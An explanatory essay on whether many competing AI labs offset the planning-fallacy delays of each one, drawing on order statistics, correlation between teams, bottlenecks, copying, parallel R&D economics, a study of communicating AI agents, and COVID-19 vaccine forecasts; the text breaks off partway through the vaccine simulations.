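# Whether Many Competing AI Labs Offset the Delays of Each One

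## The first of many teams: the arithmetic

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a milestone often rely on the plans of the companies building it. Most large projects finish later than the people in charge predicted, which is a good reason to add time to any date an AI company announces. But several companies are usually pursuing the same milestone, and for everyone else the date that matters is when the first one reaches it. The first team can be early even when the average team is late. How much of the usual delay this cancels depends on both probability and facts about the companies, and the probability calculation shows which facts matter.

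Suppose five AI labs, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models, each plan to spend 24 months building a system that can do a certain kind of research on its own. If projects like this take 36 months on average, the average lab's *slippage*, meaning how much later a project finishes than planned, is 12 months. The *earliest finish* is the date when the first of the five labs is done, which statisticians call the minimum or first order statistic. In this example, the average earliest finish can lie anywhere from month 25.5 to month 36, depending mostly on how much of the delay affects all five labs at once.

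### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to predict that one's own project will finish sooner than similar projects usually do. People will readily agree that their past projects ran late and still believe the current plan.

The classic measurement comes from Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students in the last term of an honours thesis and asked each to predict as accurately as possible when they would finish. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The 55.5-day average leaves out four students who still had not submitted a thesis two terms later, so the true average was somewhat longer. Only 29.7% finished by their best estimate, and 10.8% by the date they gave for everything going as well as it possibly could. Fewer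 than half finished even by the date they gave for everything going as badly as possible.

Still, students who expected to take longer tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual days. A plan can therefore help predict which projects will take longer, even if it is wrong about how many days each will take.

Bent Flyvbjerg is the usual authority on large projects. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), he writes that about one in ten megaprojects, which typically cost a billion dollars or more, finishes on schedule. Preliminary figures for dams show an average delay of 45%. At that rate, a dam planned to take ten years would take fourteen and a half.

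Another number, 8.5%, is the share of big projects that finish both on budget and on time, according to the summary of Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's book *How Big Things Get Done* at the Next Big Idea Club, though people often quote it as the share that finish on time. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, in strategy+business, reports the complementary figure: 91.5% of projects in a database of more than 16,000 go over budget, over schedule or both. The share that finish on time must be at least 8.5%, and may be a good deal higher, because it also includes projects that finish on time but over budget. For software, *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (Little, 2006) cites the Standish CHAOS Report, an industry survey in which 20% of projects finished on time against their original plan.

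So 10% is a reasonable rough estimate of the chance that one big project keeps to its schedule, and 20% is plausible, though neither number is based on data from AI labs.

### A small chance, taken several times

Write p for the chance that a single team meets a given date. It misses with chance 1 − p. If the teams are independent, so that one team's luck carries no information about another's, the chance that all n of them miss is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one team makes it is whatever remains:

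1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of five teams has an independent 10% chance of meeting a date, the chance that all five miss it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one meets it is 41%. With ten teams, that chance rises to 65%. So at least one team may well meet a date that any single team would very probably miss. This is the whole statistical argument for taking short forecasts seriously, and the arithmetic is correct.

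In *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012) tested the formula on search programs that make random choices, so that the same program may take a second or an hour on the same problem. They ran many copies at once and stopped when the first one found a solution. If F(t) is the chance that one copy has finished by time t, the chance that the fastest of n has finished is 1 − (1 − F(t))ⁿ, which is the same formula with the date left as a variable. The predicted speed-up matched the measured one very well up to about 100 processors and was off by about 20% at 256. The formula did well here, in a setting where independence holds almost by construction, because copies of a program share no suppliers, staff or published papers.

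The chance that at least one team meets the date depends heavily on p. With the Standish survey's figure of 20%, that chance is 67% for five teams and 89% for ten. With p = 1%, it is only 5% for five teams and 10% for ten. When p is small, the result is close to n times p, so if one team has almost no chance of meeting a date, five teams still have very little. Anyone who uses the argument therefore needs a decent estimate of how often a single team is very early, which is harder to find than an average delay.

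### Late disasters and early surprises

Suppose the five labs finish after 27, 33, 36, 40 and 44 months. The average is 36 months and the earliest finish is 27. If the slowest lab runs into serious trouble and takes 144 months instead of 44, the average rises to 56 months, but the earliest finish is still 27. If instead the fastest lab gets lucky and finishes in 21 months, the average falls only to 34.8 months, while the earliest finish comes six months sooner.

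The distribution of project delays has a long right tail of projects that overrun enormously. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) examined 5,392 information technology projects and found that large cost overruns follow a power law, which means extreme cases are far more common than under a bell curve. The record overrun was a small customisation job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. Schedule overruns, measured for 962 of the projects, also followed a power law, with a less extreme tail. The paper also reports an earlier study by Little of 106 software projects at one company, which on average took twice as long as estimated. The worst overran by nearly 700%.

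Disasters like these raise the average slippage but have almost no effect on the earliest finish, because a team that takes seven times as long as planned was never going to be first. Average slippage is therefore a poor guide to the date of the first success. In the same study's cost data, the mean project cost 1.8 times its budget, yet the median project came in on budget, and overruns and underruns were about equally common. If schedules followed the same pattern, p would be near one half, and at least one of five independent teams would be on time 97% of the time. Flyvbjerg's figure of one in ten suggests that megaproject schedules do not follow that pattern, but nobody could tell this from the mean alone.

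The earliest finish depends on the left tail, the projects that finish unusually soon, and project records are systematically unreliable about early finishes. Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, a paper on project scheduling, describe "hidden earliness", in which people who finish a task early often report that it finished exactly on time. In the log of one residential construction project, they found suspiciously many tasks with durations exactly equal to the estimates. *True estimates reduce project risk*, from the Project Management Institute, illustrates the mechanism with a team member who finishes early and then spends the remaining days on extra research. Both sources are about tasks inside a project, and the habit may not carry over to whole companies in a race, where being first is rewarded and nobody has much reason to hold back a finished product. If it doesn't, ordinary project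 records understate how early a competitor can finish. This is a guess, but it favours the argument from many teams.

### Splitting the delay

So far the teams have been independent, which real rivals seldom are. A shortage of some part that all of them need, for instance, delays them all. The remedy is to split each finishing time into two parts. The *shared delay* is the part that hits every team at once, and the *own delay* is the part peculiar to one team. With Tᵢ for the finishing time of team i, a standard model is

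Tᵢ = μ + σ(√ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ)

Here μ is the average finishing time and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the times scatter around μ. Z is the luck that all teams share, and εᵢ is the private luck of team i. Z and the εᵢ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The *correlation* ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in finishing times that comes from common causes. The teams are independent when ρ = 0 and all finish on the same day when ρ = 1. The square roots keep each team's total spread at σ whatever the value of ρ.

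Now look for the smallest of the Tᵢ. The terms μ and σ√ρ Z are the same for every team, so they play no part in who wins. The winner is simply the team with the lowest εᵢ. On average Z is zero and drops out, and the lowest of n standard normal draws lies at −mₙ, where mₙ is a number that depends only on n. That gives

expected earliest finish = μ − σ√(1 − ρ) mₙ

Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, worked out the general version, in which one gets the averages for correlated draws from those for independent ones. There is no simple formula for mₙ, but tables exist. The essayist Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, lists 0.564 for two draws, 0.846 for three, 1.163 for five and 1.539 for ten. (The table is for the highest draw. The bell curve is symmetrical, so the lowest is the same number with a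 minus sign.)

In the five-lab example, each lab plans to finish in 24 months but takes 36 on average, with σ set at 9 months. A single lab then meets its plan about 9% of the time, close to Flyvbjerg's one in ten. If the labs are independent, the first finishes on average at 36 − 9 × 1.163, or month 25.5, which is only 1.5 months late, compared with 12 for a single lab. If half of the variation is shared, √(1 − ρ) is 0.707 and the first lab finishes on average at month 28.6. The table extends this calculation.

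| Correlation ρ | Expected earliest finish (month) | Share of the 12-month slippage offset | Chance that at least one lab meets the 24-month plan | Effective number of teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5 | 87% | 38% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 28.6 | 62% | 27% | just under 3 |
| 0.8 | 31.3 | 39% | 19% | just under 2 |
| 0.95 | 33.7 | 20% | 14% | between 1 and 2 |
| 1 | 36.0 | 0% | 9% | 1 |

The last column gives the *effective number of teams*, which is how many fully independent teams would produce the same gain as the actual, correlated ones. At ρ = 0.5, the gain from five teams is 0.707 × 1.163 = 0.822 standard deviations, slightly less than the 0.846 from three independent teams. At ρ = 0.8, where the five teams share four fifths of their luck, the gain is 0.520, slightly less than the 0.564 from two independent teams.

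The gain declines slowly at first. Because of the square root, sharing half the variation removes less than a third of the benefit, so a critic who shows only that rivals have some troubles in common has not weakened the argument much. The decline is steeper near the other end, where going from ρ = 0.8 to 0.95 halves the remaining gain.

Trietsch and Baker built a close relative of this model for tasks within a project. They multiply every task's duration by one common factor, and taking logarithms gives the same split into a shared part and an own part. To test whether the common factor was needed, they asked how surprising the total durations of five real projects from one family would have been if the tasks had been independent. Three of the five fell in the most extreme 1% at one end or the other. When part of the variation has a single source, that part does not average out. Their evidence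 is about tasks, not competing firms, and the value of ρ for AI labs can only be settled with data.

The gaps between the teams' finishing times help measure the gain from having several teams, because the shared delay moves all the teams together and cancels out of the gaps. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the average distance between the highest and lowest of n draws. For five draws it is 2.326 standard deviations, exactly twice 1.163, so the gain from having several teams is half the average distance between first and last. In the example, five independent labs would finish about 21 months apart from first to last, and at ρ = 0.8 about 9 months apart. Rivals that tend to finish within a few months of each other therefore cannot be gaining much from their number. However, a single race is a noisy measurement, and copying between teams can also shrink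 the gaps by pulling the later teams forward.

### Spread and numbers

In the expression σ√(1 − ρ) mₙ, the number of teams affects only mₙ. The gain is also proportional to σ√(1 − ρ), the spread of each team's own delays. If σ is 3 months instead of 9, the first of five independent labs finishes at month 32.5. Having many competitors therefore brings the first result forward only a little if they all run late by about the same amount. It helps more when their delays differ, for instance because they try different methods.

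The example assumes a standard deviation of 9 months, a quarter of the average. Trietsch and Baker report much wider variation for tasks within projects, with standard deviations from about 0.37 times the average to more than twice the average. Whole projects should vary less than their tasks, since delays on some tasks are partly offset by early finishes on others, but if a quarter is too small, the gain is larger. With a standard deviation of 13 months and no correlation between labs, the first of five labs would finish before month 21, ahead of plan.

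The number of labs matters less than one might expect, because each added lab helps less than the last. In the example with independent labs, the second lab brings the expected earliest finish forward by 5.1 months, the third by another 2.5, the fourth by 1.6, the fifth by 1.2 and the tenth by half a month. Gwern gives a simple upper bound for mₙ, the square root of 2 log n, which grows more and more slowly as n increases. Doubling the gain from five labs takes about sixty labs.

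Correlation between labs further reduces the benefit of adding more. With ρ = 0.8, going from five labs to ten moves the earliest finish from month 31.3 to month 29.8, and the ten labs are worth fewer than two and a half independent ones.

The model also assumes that all teams are equally good, and simply counting competitors involves the same mistake. Suppose there are two independent labs, one that takes 36 months on average and one that takes 48. The slower lab will occasionally finish first, but it brings the expected earliest finish forward by only about 1.2 months, compared with 5.1 months for a second lab as fast as the leader. With two leaders and eight stragglers, the expected earliest finish is much closer to that of two equal teams than to that of ten.

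### Steps that nobody can skip

The normal curve has no lower limit, which does no harm with five teams but gives absurd results with many. For a hundred independent labs, the formula puts the first finish at month 13.4, and for a large enough number, it would put that finish before the start.

Real projects contain steps that take a certain time whoever is doing them. Suppose each lab must wait 20 months for a new data centre, and that the rest of the work takes 16 months on average and varies from lab to lab. Let C be the length of the common step and Xᵢ the time that team i needs for everything else. Then

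T = C + min Xᵢ

where T is the earliest finish and min Xᵢ is the smallest of the Xᵢ. More teams can shrink the second term towards nothing. They do not touch C. With any number of labs the milestone comes after month 20, and the most that competition can do is cut the total from 36 months to 20. If the data centres themselves are three months late, the earliest finish is three months late as well, for five labs or for five hundred. A step of this kind is a *bottleneck*, an input or step that every team needs and that limits how soon any of them can finish.

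A bottleneck and a high correlation between labs' delays both weaken the argument, but only the bottleneck sets a minimum time that no lab can beat, however lucky it is. Highly correlated delays can still all turn out short, in which case every lab is early.

The distinction is easy to miss in the simplest model of a race, which assumes exponential waiting times. In that model, a team that hasn't finished yet has the same chance of finishing in any given month, however long it has worked. If one team has a chance e^(−λt) of still being unfinished at time t, where λ is its rate of success, then n independent teams are all unfinished with chance e^(−nλt). A single team working n times as fast would have the same chance of being unfinished, so having n teams divides the average waiting time by n. If each lab would take 36 months on average, the first success would come after an average of 7.2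 months with five labs and 3.6 months with ten.

This is right for a pure search, such as guessing a combination. For building something, it greatly overstates the speedup, because it assumes that a team that began yesterday is as likely to finish this month as a team in its third year. Truchet and colleagues show that if every run has a minimum duration x₀, the average time to the first success is x₀ + 1/(nλ). Only the second term shrinks as n grows, so the speedup has a limit. If one team takes 36 months on average and the minimum is 20, an unlimited number of teams would be 1.8 times as fast as one. Five teams would produce the first success at month 23.2 on average, compared with month 7.2 if there were no minimum.

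The ceiling shows up in practice. In *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction of SAT Local Search*, Arbelaez, Truchet and Codognet (2013) ran the same kind of test on logic puzzles with up to 384 processors. On one puzzle, a solver called CCASAT took 382 seconds on average, and the fastest of 500 runs took 132.5. Because even the fastest run was only about three times as fast as the average, running many copies had little to offer, and adding processors did not improve the solving time by much. Another solver, whose running times varied more, was slower on one processor but in general gained more from running many copies.

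The first finish among the five labs also depends on the shape of the distribution, even with the average held at 36 months, the standard deviation at 9 and the correlation at zero. With a normal curve, the first lab finishes at month 25.5 on average, and the chance that at least one lab meets the 24-month plan is 38%. A lognormal curve, which is lopsided towards long delays, moves the first finish to month 26.6 and lowers that chance to 28%. Little found that this curve fits durations well, as did Trietsch and Baker. An exponential curve with a minimum duration must start at month 27 to match the same average and spread, so the first finish averages month 28.8 and no lab ever meets the plan. Two observers could therefore agree on the average delay, the spread and the number of competitors, and still differ by about three months on the first finish because they disagree about the fastest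 possible time.

Marathon runners are a useful comparison because they certainly have a minimum possible time. In *Crowding at the Front of the Marathon Packs*, Sabhapandit, Majumdar and Redner (2008) first modelled marathon times using a distribution with no minimum. The winning time then fell towards zero as the field grew, which is plainly wrong. When they added a minimum of one and three quarter hours, the curve roughly followed the real data. In the big-city races they studied, the first ten finishers came in only 20 to 60 seconds apart on average, although some races had tens of thousands of runners.

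## Shared obstacles, copying and split resources

The formulas for independent teams leave out the ways rival AI labs change each other's finishing times. A lab can finish sooner by using a method that a rival has published, or by hiring the engineers who developed it. It may finish later if a rival has bought the chips it was counting on. Economists took up the subject in the 1950s, when the US Air Force wanted to know whether paying for several attempts at the same thing was wasteful.

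### Paying for several attempts

Parallel projects were often worth the money, as Nelson argued in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), a paper for the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force on research. The case for them is clearest when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which of several designs is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

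Nelson gives the example of a new fighter aircraft in a later paper, from 1961, and Scherer (2011) works through the numbers in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is good, in which case it needs another 20 months and $50 million. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another 50 months and $100 million to work. With one prototype, the Air Force can expect to wait 58 months and pay $90 million. With two built in parallel, only one has to be good, and the expected wait falls to 50.8 months. The expected cost also falls, to $88 million, because the second prototype adds $10 million but reduces the expected cost of later development by $12 million.

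After the second prototype, saving time costs money. A third saves another 4.3 months and adds $2.8 million, and a fourth saves 2.6 months and adds $5.7 million. If a month's delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best. The Air Force waits at least 40 months however many it pays for, because even a good design needs 20 months of prototyping and 20 of development. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that RAND's researchers concluded that attempts beyond three or four added little.

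Trying the designs one after another is cheaper but slower. Scherer calculates that building up to three prototypes in sequence, starting a new one only if the last was poor, costs $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. Parallel attempts save time for more money, and more of them are worth funding when the result is more valuable. This is one reason to expect the most valuable milestones to attract the most competitors.

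These figures assume that the designs turn out good or bad independently. If the two prototypes always turned out alike, say because both relied on the same new engine, the second would add $10 million and save no time. If half the variation were common to both, the second would save 3.6 months, half as much as before, and the total cost would be $94 million, more than with one prototype. The second prototype pays for itself only if the correlation between the two is below about 0.17.

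Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, calculated the chance of at least one success with the same formula used above. He listed independence between approaches among his "greatly simplifying assumptions" and then considered what happens without it. Ideas may pass between approaches, or specialised equipment may become affordable once enough people need it, and either would raise everyone's chances. But when one organisation runs all the approaches, they tend to follow a narrow line that its leaders favour, as with the Air Force's early preference for one way of protecting missiles from the heat of re-entry.

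### Why rivals choose similar methods

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, argue that competing companies choose research projects that are too similar. This may seem surprising, since each company has its own leaders and every reason to find what the others have missed. Earlier models of research races could not address whether competition makes projects too similar, because they assumed that the projects' risks were either independent or perfectly correlated.

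In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, two firms each choose a research project from a line that runs from 0 to 1, one firm from the left half and the other from the right. The closer together the two projects are, the more strongly their results are correlated. Projects cost least in the middle and more towards the ends, where the methods are more unusual. The projects yield results of quality x₁ and x₂, which can also stand for speed (one divided by the development time). Society uses only the better result, so it gains max(x₁, x₂) minus what both firms spent. The firm with the better result collects its full value, and the other gets nothing. They prove that, under some symmetry conditions, the firms choose projects closer to the middle than is best for society.

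An example simpler than their model shows why. Suppose two labs use the same standard method, which has a 40% chance of working and works either for both or for neither. If both labs succeed, each is equally likely to be first, so each has a 20% chance of winning. One lab now considers an unusual method that has a 20% chance of working, whether or not the standard one works. If it switches, the chance that at least one lab succeeds rises from 40% to 52%, but its own chance of winning falls to 16%. Its rival's chance rises to 36%, because the rival would be the only lab using the standard method. The lab therefore stays with the standard method. It would switch for its own sake only if the unusual method had more than a 25% chance of working.

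The result depends on unusual methods being more expensive or less promising. If they were just as good, the two firms would move to opposite ends of the line on their own. The theorem also gives only the direction of the bias, not a value for the correlation ρ. Rivals may be more alike than is efficient and still be fairly varied.

Two further results in the same paper favour an early first finish. When projects are independent, firms in a winner-takes-all race spend more than is efficient, which shortens the average time. Under an extra condition on the distribution, they also take bigger risks, which helps by widening the spread of each team's own delays. Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, finds that more intense competition increases the variety of projects and that a merger reduces it. This is consistent with Dasgupta and Maskin, who compare competing firms with an ideal plan, while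 Letina compares more competition with less. Letina's result does mean that having more rivals is no reason in itself to assume a higher ρ.

### Copying between teams

Rivals tend to finish at similar times when they use similar methods or copy one another. *Copying* here means using another team's result or method, whether through publication, staff moves or imitation. Similar methods make the first finish later, while copying makes it earlier.

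Suppose a milestone takes two steps. Lab A needs 4 months for the first and 12 for the second, while Lab B needs 10 and 5. Working alone, A finishes in month 16 and B in month 15. If each lab can copy a step as soon as the other has solved it, B copies A's first step in month 4 and completes the second five months later. Both labs then have the result in month 9.

In general, let Xᵢⱼ be the time that lab i needs for step j. Then

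Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ ≤ minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ

The left side is the finishing time when the labs share every step, and the right side is the earliest finishing time when they share nothing. The inequality always holds because the fastest time for a step is never longer than any one lab's time for it, so the sum of the fastest times is never longer than any one lab's total. The two sides are equal only if one lab is at least as fast as the others at every step, and that lab would gain nothing from copying.

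Sharing finished steps can save a lot of time. The five independent labs in the earlier example took 36 months on average, with a standard deviation of 9, and the first finished at month 25.5. If the work consists of four equal steps with independent delays, each step has a standard deviation of 4.5 months, and the fastest lab on each step saves an average of 4.5 × 1.163, or 5.2 months. If the labs share each step as soon as one of them finishes it, the first lab completes the work at about month 15. If half the variation in each step is common to all five labs, it does so at month 21, which is still earlier than month 25.5 for fully independent labs that share nothing.

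These figures assume that copying is instant and free, and that a lab that was fast at one step is no more likely to be fast at the next. In the two-lab example, B finishes in month 12 if it needs three months to understand and rebuild A's first step, but gains nothing by copying if it needs six.

Companies also have reasons to hide what they know. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) studies when a firm in a two-step race will delay or conceal its first result. But secrecy has limits. Dasgupta and Maskin quote an estimate from a history of the transistor that, by the end of 1947, perhaps 25 organisations could have made one just from knowing it was possible.

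Copying also affects how hard firms try. If rivals can freely copy each step, firms gain less from solving it first. But *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) models a two-step race and finds that both firms work harder when the one behind catches up. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much of the value lies in the final step.

Copying makes a close finish hard to interpret. A lab that can rebuild any rival's last step within three months will never be more than three months behind, however different their luck was. A short gap can therefore mean either that ρ is high and extra labs add little, or that labs copy quickly and extra labs may add a great deal.

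### The uranium plants

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a standard example of parallel research, and one that Nelson also used. One of its hardest tasks was separating uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, from natural uranium, which contains only 0.72% of it. In the spring of 1942, five methods of producing bomb material looked equally promising. James Conant, one of the programme's scientific leaders, warned that dropping some might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". For uranium, the project pursued two methods, electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion, and developed plutonium as a backup.

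Two years later, as Lenfle recounts, both uranium methods were behind schedule and neither enriched the uranium enough. In June 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the laboratory designing the bomb, proposed adding thermal diffusion, which the project had set aside at the start as less promising. He wanted it only for a first, slight enrichment. General Leslie Groves, who ran the programme, gave an engineering firm 90 days to build the plant. By the spring of 1945 the best arrangement was a chain in which thermal diffusion fed gaseous diffusion, which fed the electromagnetic plant.

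Each plant now did only the part of the job it was good at, which corresponds to the left side of the inequality. Nobody knows how many months this saved, because nobody knows when any plant would have finished alone. The plants also had a single owner, so Groves could order one to feed another. Rival companies would first have to agree on a licence, publish their methods or lose staff to each other.

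### Communicating AI agents

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) replaces the teams with AI agents, so the race can be repeated many times. The agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player must discover each game's rules and goal by playing it. Each game has six to ten levels. In some runs the agents worked alone, and in others they worked in teams and posted their findings, failures and scores in a shared folder. The test is easy for more recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, and Park and colleagues chose a model that still had room to improve.

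Averaged over all 25 games, teams of five agents completed a game in 8.0% of trials, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. It took 33 separate agents to match a team of five, so the team's effective number was 33. For teams of three, it was 13. The gain came from a few games, since teams of five completed only four of them. In one of those four, agents working alone failed all 64 attempts, while the teams succeeded 65% of the time. Teams of five may have done better partly because they worked longer, since they wrote nearly twice as much text as five separate agents. But 33 separate agents wrote almost five times as much as the team.

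A second task, packing irregular tiles into a small rectangle, shows that an agent may need little information to copy another's method. One agent thought of placing each tile where it touched as many occupied cells as possible, but its program ran too slowly for the idea to help. A second agent rebuilt the method from the written description, without looking at the code, and made it efficient. A third improved the scoring rule, and the team reached a packing score of 0.945. The best of 60 agents working alone scored 0.883 in the same time, and the previous record was 0.894.

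Sharing did not always help. Below about 400,000 tokens of output per agent (a token is a short piece of text), separate agents did better, because communication takes effort before it brings any benefit. Sharing also didn't help on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Pairs of communicating agents succeeded 60.7% of the time and the better of two separate agents 62.4%, a difference that means little with so few trials. In ARC-AGI-3, completing a level proves that an agent has made progress, but Terminal-Bench officially checks the work only at the end, so an agent often cannot tell whether a partner's half-finished work is worth copying.

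Agents may also copy each other so much that they all search in the same place. Park and colleagues model this by treating k agents as a smaller number, g, of separate groups. In the example of the five labs with four shared steps, if copying leaves only two separate lines of work, the first lab finishes at month 25.8, slightly later than if the labs had never shared anything.

These agents had instructions to publish what they found and to start with different approaches, while rival companies keep many of their methods secret. The ratio of 33 to five therefore suggests that sharing can matter more than the number of agents, but it is less useful as an estimate for AI labs.

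### Dividing a fixed supply

So far every new competitor has brought its own people and machines. *Compute* is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. If it is scarce, a new lab that gets some leaves less for the others. The same goes for experienced researchers.

The usual starting point is the patent-race model in *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979). Each of n identical firms invests an amount x, which sets its chance h(x) of finishing in any given month. As in the exponential race described earlier, the first success takes 1/(n·h(x)) months on average. As more firms join, each invests less because it is less likely to win, but under a mild stability condition the first success still comes earlier.

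*Distributional Competition* (2026), which doesn't assume any particular kind of search, reaches the related result that competing firms make breakthroughs earlier than they would under a planner acting for all of them. In Loury's model, however, firms can buy as much research as they are willing to pay for.

Suppose instead that the total supply is fixed at K and that n labs divide it equally. The combined success rate is then

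n · h(K/n)

When total resources are fixed, doubling the number of labs halves what each one has. The combined success rate then rises only if a lab with half the resources keeps more than half of its success rate, which means that returns are diminishing. If returns are constant, five labs are as fast as one lab with all the resources.

Diminishing returns are plausible, as Scherer notes that assigning more talent to a project speeds it up by less and less. If, for example, a lab's success rate h is proportional to its resources raised to the power 0.7, then n labs that split a supply K equally have a combined rate proportional to K^0.7 × n^0.3. Since 5^0.3 is about 1.62, five labs would reach the first success about 1.6 times as fast as one lab with the whole supply. If each of the five had a full supply of its own, they would reach it five times as fast.

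A lab may also need a minimum amount of compute to do anything useful. Suppose only a lab's compute beyond 15% of the total supply counts, again raised to the power 0.7. The table shows the average number of months to the first success, assuming an average of 36 months for one lab with all the compute.

| Number of labs | Each lab has a full supply | Fixed supply, diminishing returns | Fixed supply, with a minimum scale |
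|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| 2 | 18.0 | 29.2 | 33.5 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 22.2 | 52.3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 18.0 | never |

With a minimum scale, two labs are slightly better than one, five are much worse, and with ten, every lab falls below the threshold. The best number of labs is the one that maximizes h(x)/x, the success per unit of resources. Companies that are free to enter a race may keep entering past that number. Loury showed that when returns increase at first, firms enter until no profit is left, and each ends up smaller than its most efficient size.

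The table assumes exponential waiting times, so it has the limits described earlier. One is that such models ignore what a firm has already learned (Doraszelski 2003). A lab that loses a tenth of its compute in the third year of a project is probably set back less than the formula implies, because it keeps that knowledge.

Park and colleagues ran a small test of both effects on two of the ARC-AGI-3 games. On one game, a single agent with five times the normal number of moves never finished. When the same total was divided equally among five separate agents, the best of them finished about 8% of the time. The researchers then divided the normal number of moves for one agent among five communicating agents. On both games, this team did worse than a single agent with all the moves, and on one it never got past the first level.

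Over a few months, the supply of chips and experienced researchers is nearly fixed, so a lab that wants more has to take them from someone else. Over several years, a race with a valuable prize attracts investment, manufacturers can build more factories, and universities can train more people, so some of what a new competitor uses would not otherwise have existed.

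## COVID-19 vaccines in 2020

The search for a COVID-19 vaccine is probably the best example for the argument that having many teams offsets the delays of each one. More than 200 groups took part, using very different technologies, and forecasters estimated in advance the probability of a vaccine arriving by various dates. The first vaccines arrived in December 2020, sooner than most forecasters had expected.

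There were 235 candidate vaccines in September 2020, according to *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Center for Global Development. The candidates used at least seven *platforms*, the basic technologies behind vaccines. There were 92 protein subunit vaccines, which contain a piece of the virus's protein. Another 14 candidates used inactivated virus, and about 50 used viral vectors, which are other viruses that carry a coronavirus gene into the body. The 30 RNA vaccines gave the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein. Regulators had never licensed an RNA vaccine against any infectious disease.

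Most of the 235 candidates had little chance of finishing first. Of these, 196 had not yet begun testing in people, and 178 came from universities or small companies without major funding. Only ten had large outside funding. A vaccine normally has to pass three phases of human trials and then a regulator's review. Phases 1 and 2 test safety, dose and immune response in small groups, and phase 3 tests whether the vaccine prevents disease in thousands of people.

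### What forecasters expected

McDonnell and colleagues used historical figures in which a simple vaccine takes 9.4 years from the first laboratory work to the end of phase 3, and a complex one takes 12.7 years. Few people in 2020 expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take that long. *A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development*, by Sanicas, Sanicas and colleagues (2020), gave the experts' estimate as 12 to 18 months. *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* reports that most of the more than 1,000 virus researchers surveyed in May 2020 thought a vaccine was likely within 18 months. The paper calls this very optimistic, since even the Ebola vaccine had taken five years.

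Professional forecasters were more cautious. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts from people with good track records, put the chance of a widely available vaccine before April 2021 at only 9%, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *‘Superforecasters’ Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020). The authorisations of December 2020 don't by themselves prove that forecast wrong, because wide availability also depends on manufacturing.

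McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu's *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* pooled predictions about the first vaccine from 10 scientists and 11 forecasters with strong records. The group's median date for the first approval in the US or the EU, emergency approvals included, was May 2021 when surveyed in June 2020 and April 2021 when surveyed in July. Its median date for a US emergency authorisation was February 2021 in the August survey and January 2021 in the September survey. In June the group also gave only a 12% chance that a vaccine would prove at least 70% effective by 10 December. By then Pfizer and BioNTech had reported that their vaccine was 95% effective.

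The clearest forecasting error was in a late June survey of 28 vaccine experts (Kish, 2020, *McGill-CMU Study*). Each expert gave a best guess, a soonest date and a latest date. For the first results from a large trial, the average best guess was March 2021 and the average soonest date was December 2020, but Pfizer announced its results on 9 November. For a vaccine for the people at highest risk, the average soonest date was February 2021, but vaccination began in December.

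This is the reverse of what happened to the thesis students, most of whom missed even their worst-case dates. But the experts were predicting other people's work, and most of them were less optimistic than the US officials who spoke of early 2021. Adding several months to the official date, as the planning fallacy would suggest, made a forecast less accurate.

### Thirty thousand simulated races

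McDonnell and colleagues approached 80 experts, and 16 agreed to an interview. These experts estimated each platform's chance of success and how long each phase would take. For phase 3, the model used estimates of 3 months at best, 9 months most likely and 18 months at worst. The researchers then simulated the race 30,000 times, drawing a random length and result for each phase of each candidate.

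The candidates in the model were not independent. When one of them succeeded or failed in a phase, the program adjusted the chances of the others on its platform:

P′ = P + C(A − P)

Here P is the old chance of passing that phase, P′ is the new one, and A is the share of the platform's candidates that have passed it so far. C measures how much the platform's candidates have in common. The researchers set C at 0.5 for viral vectors but at 0.125 for RNA vaccines, because most of the experts who commented thought that one RNA result would reveal little about the others. A success in phase 3 therefore raised the other candidates' chance from 50% to 75% for viral vectors and from 47% to 54% for RNA vaccines.

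The simulations also included two delays that could affect vaccines on any platform. In 30% of the simulations, an event such as a safety scare or a fall in infections slowed every phase 3 trial by 50%. Once more than six vaccines had reached phase 3, trials of later vaccines ran 50% more slowly because they had to compete for sites.

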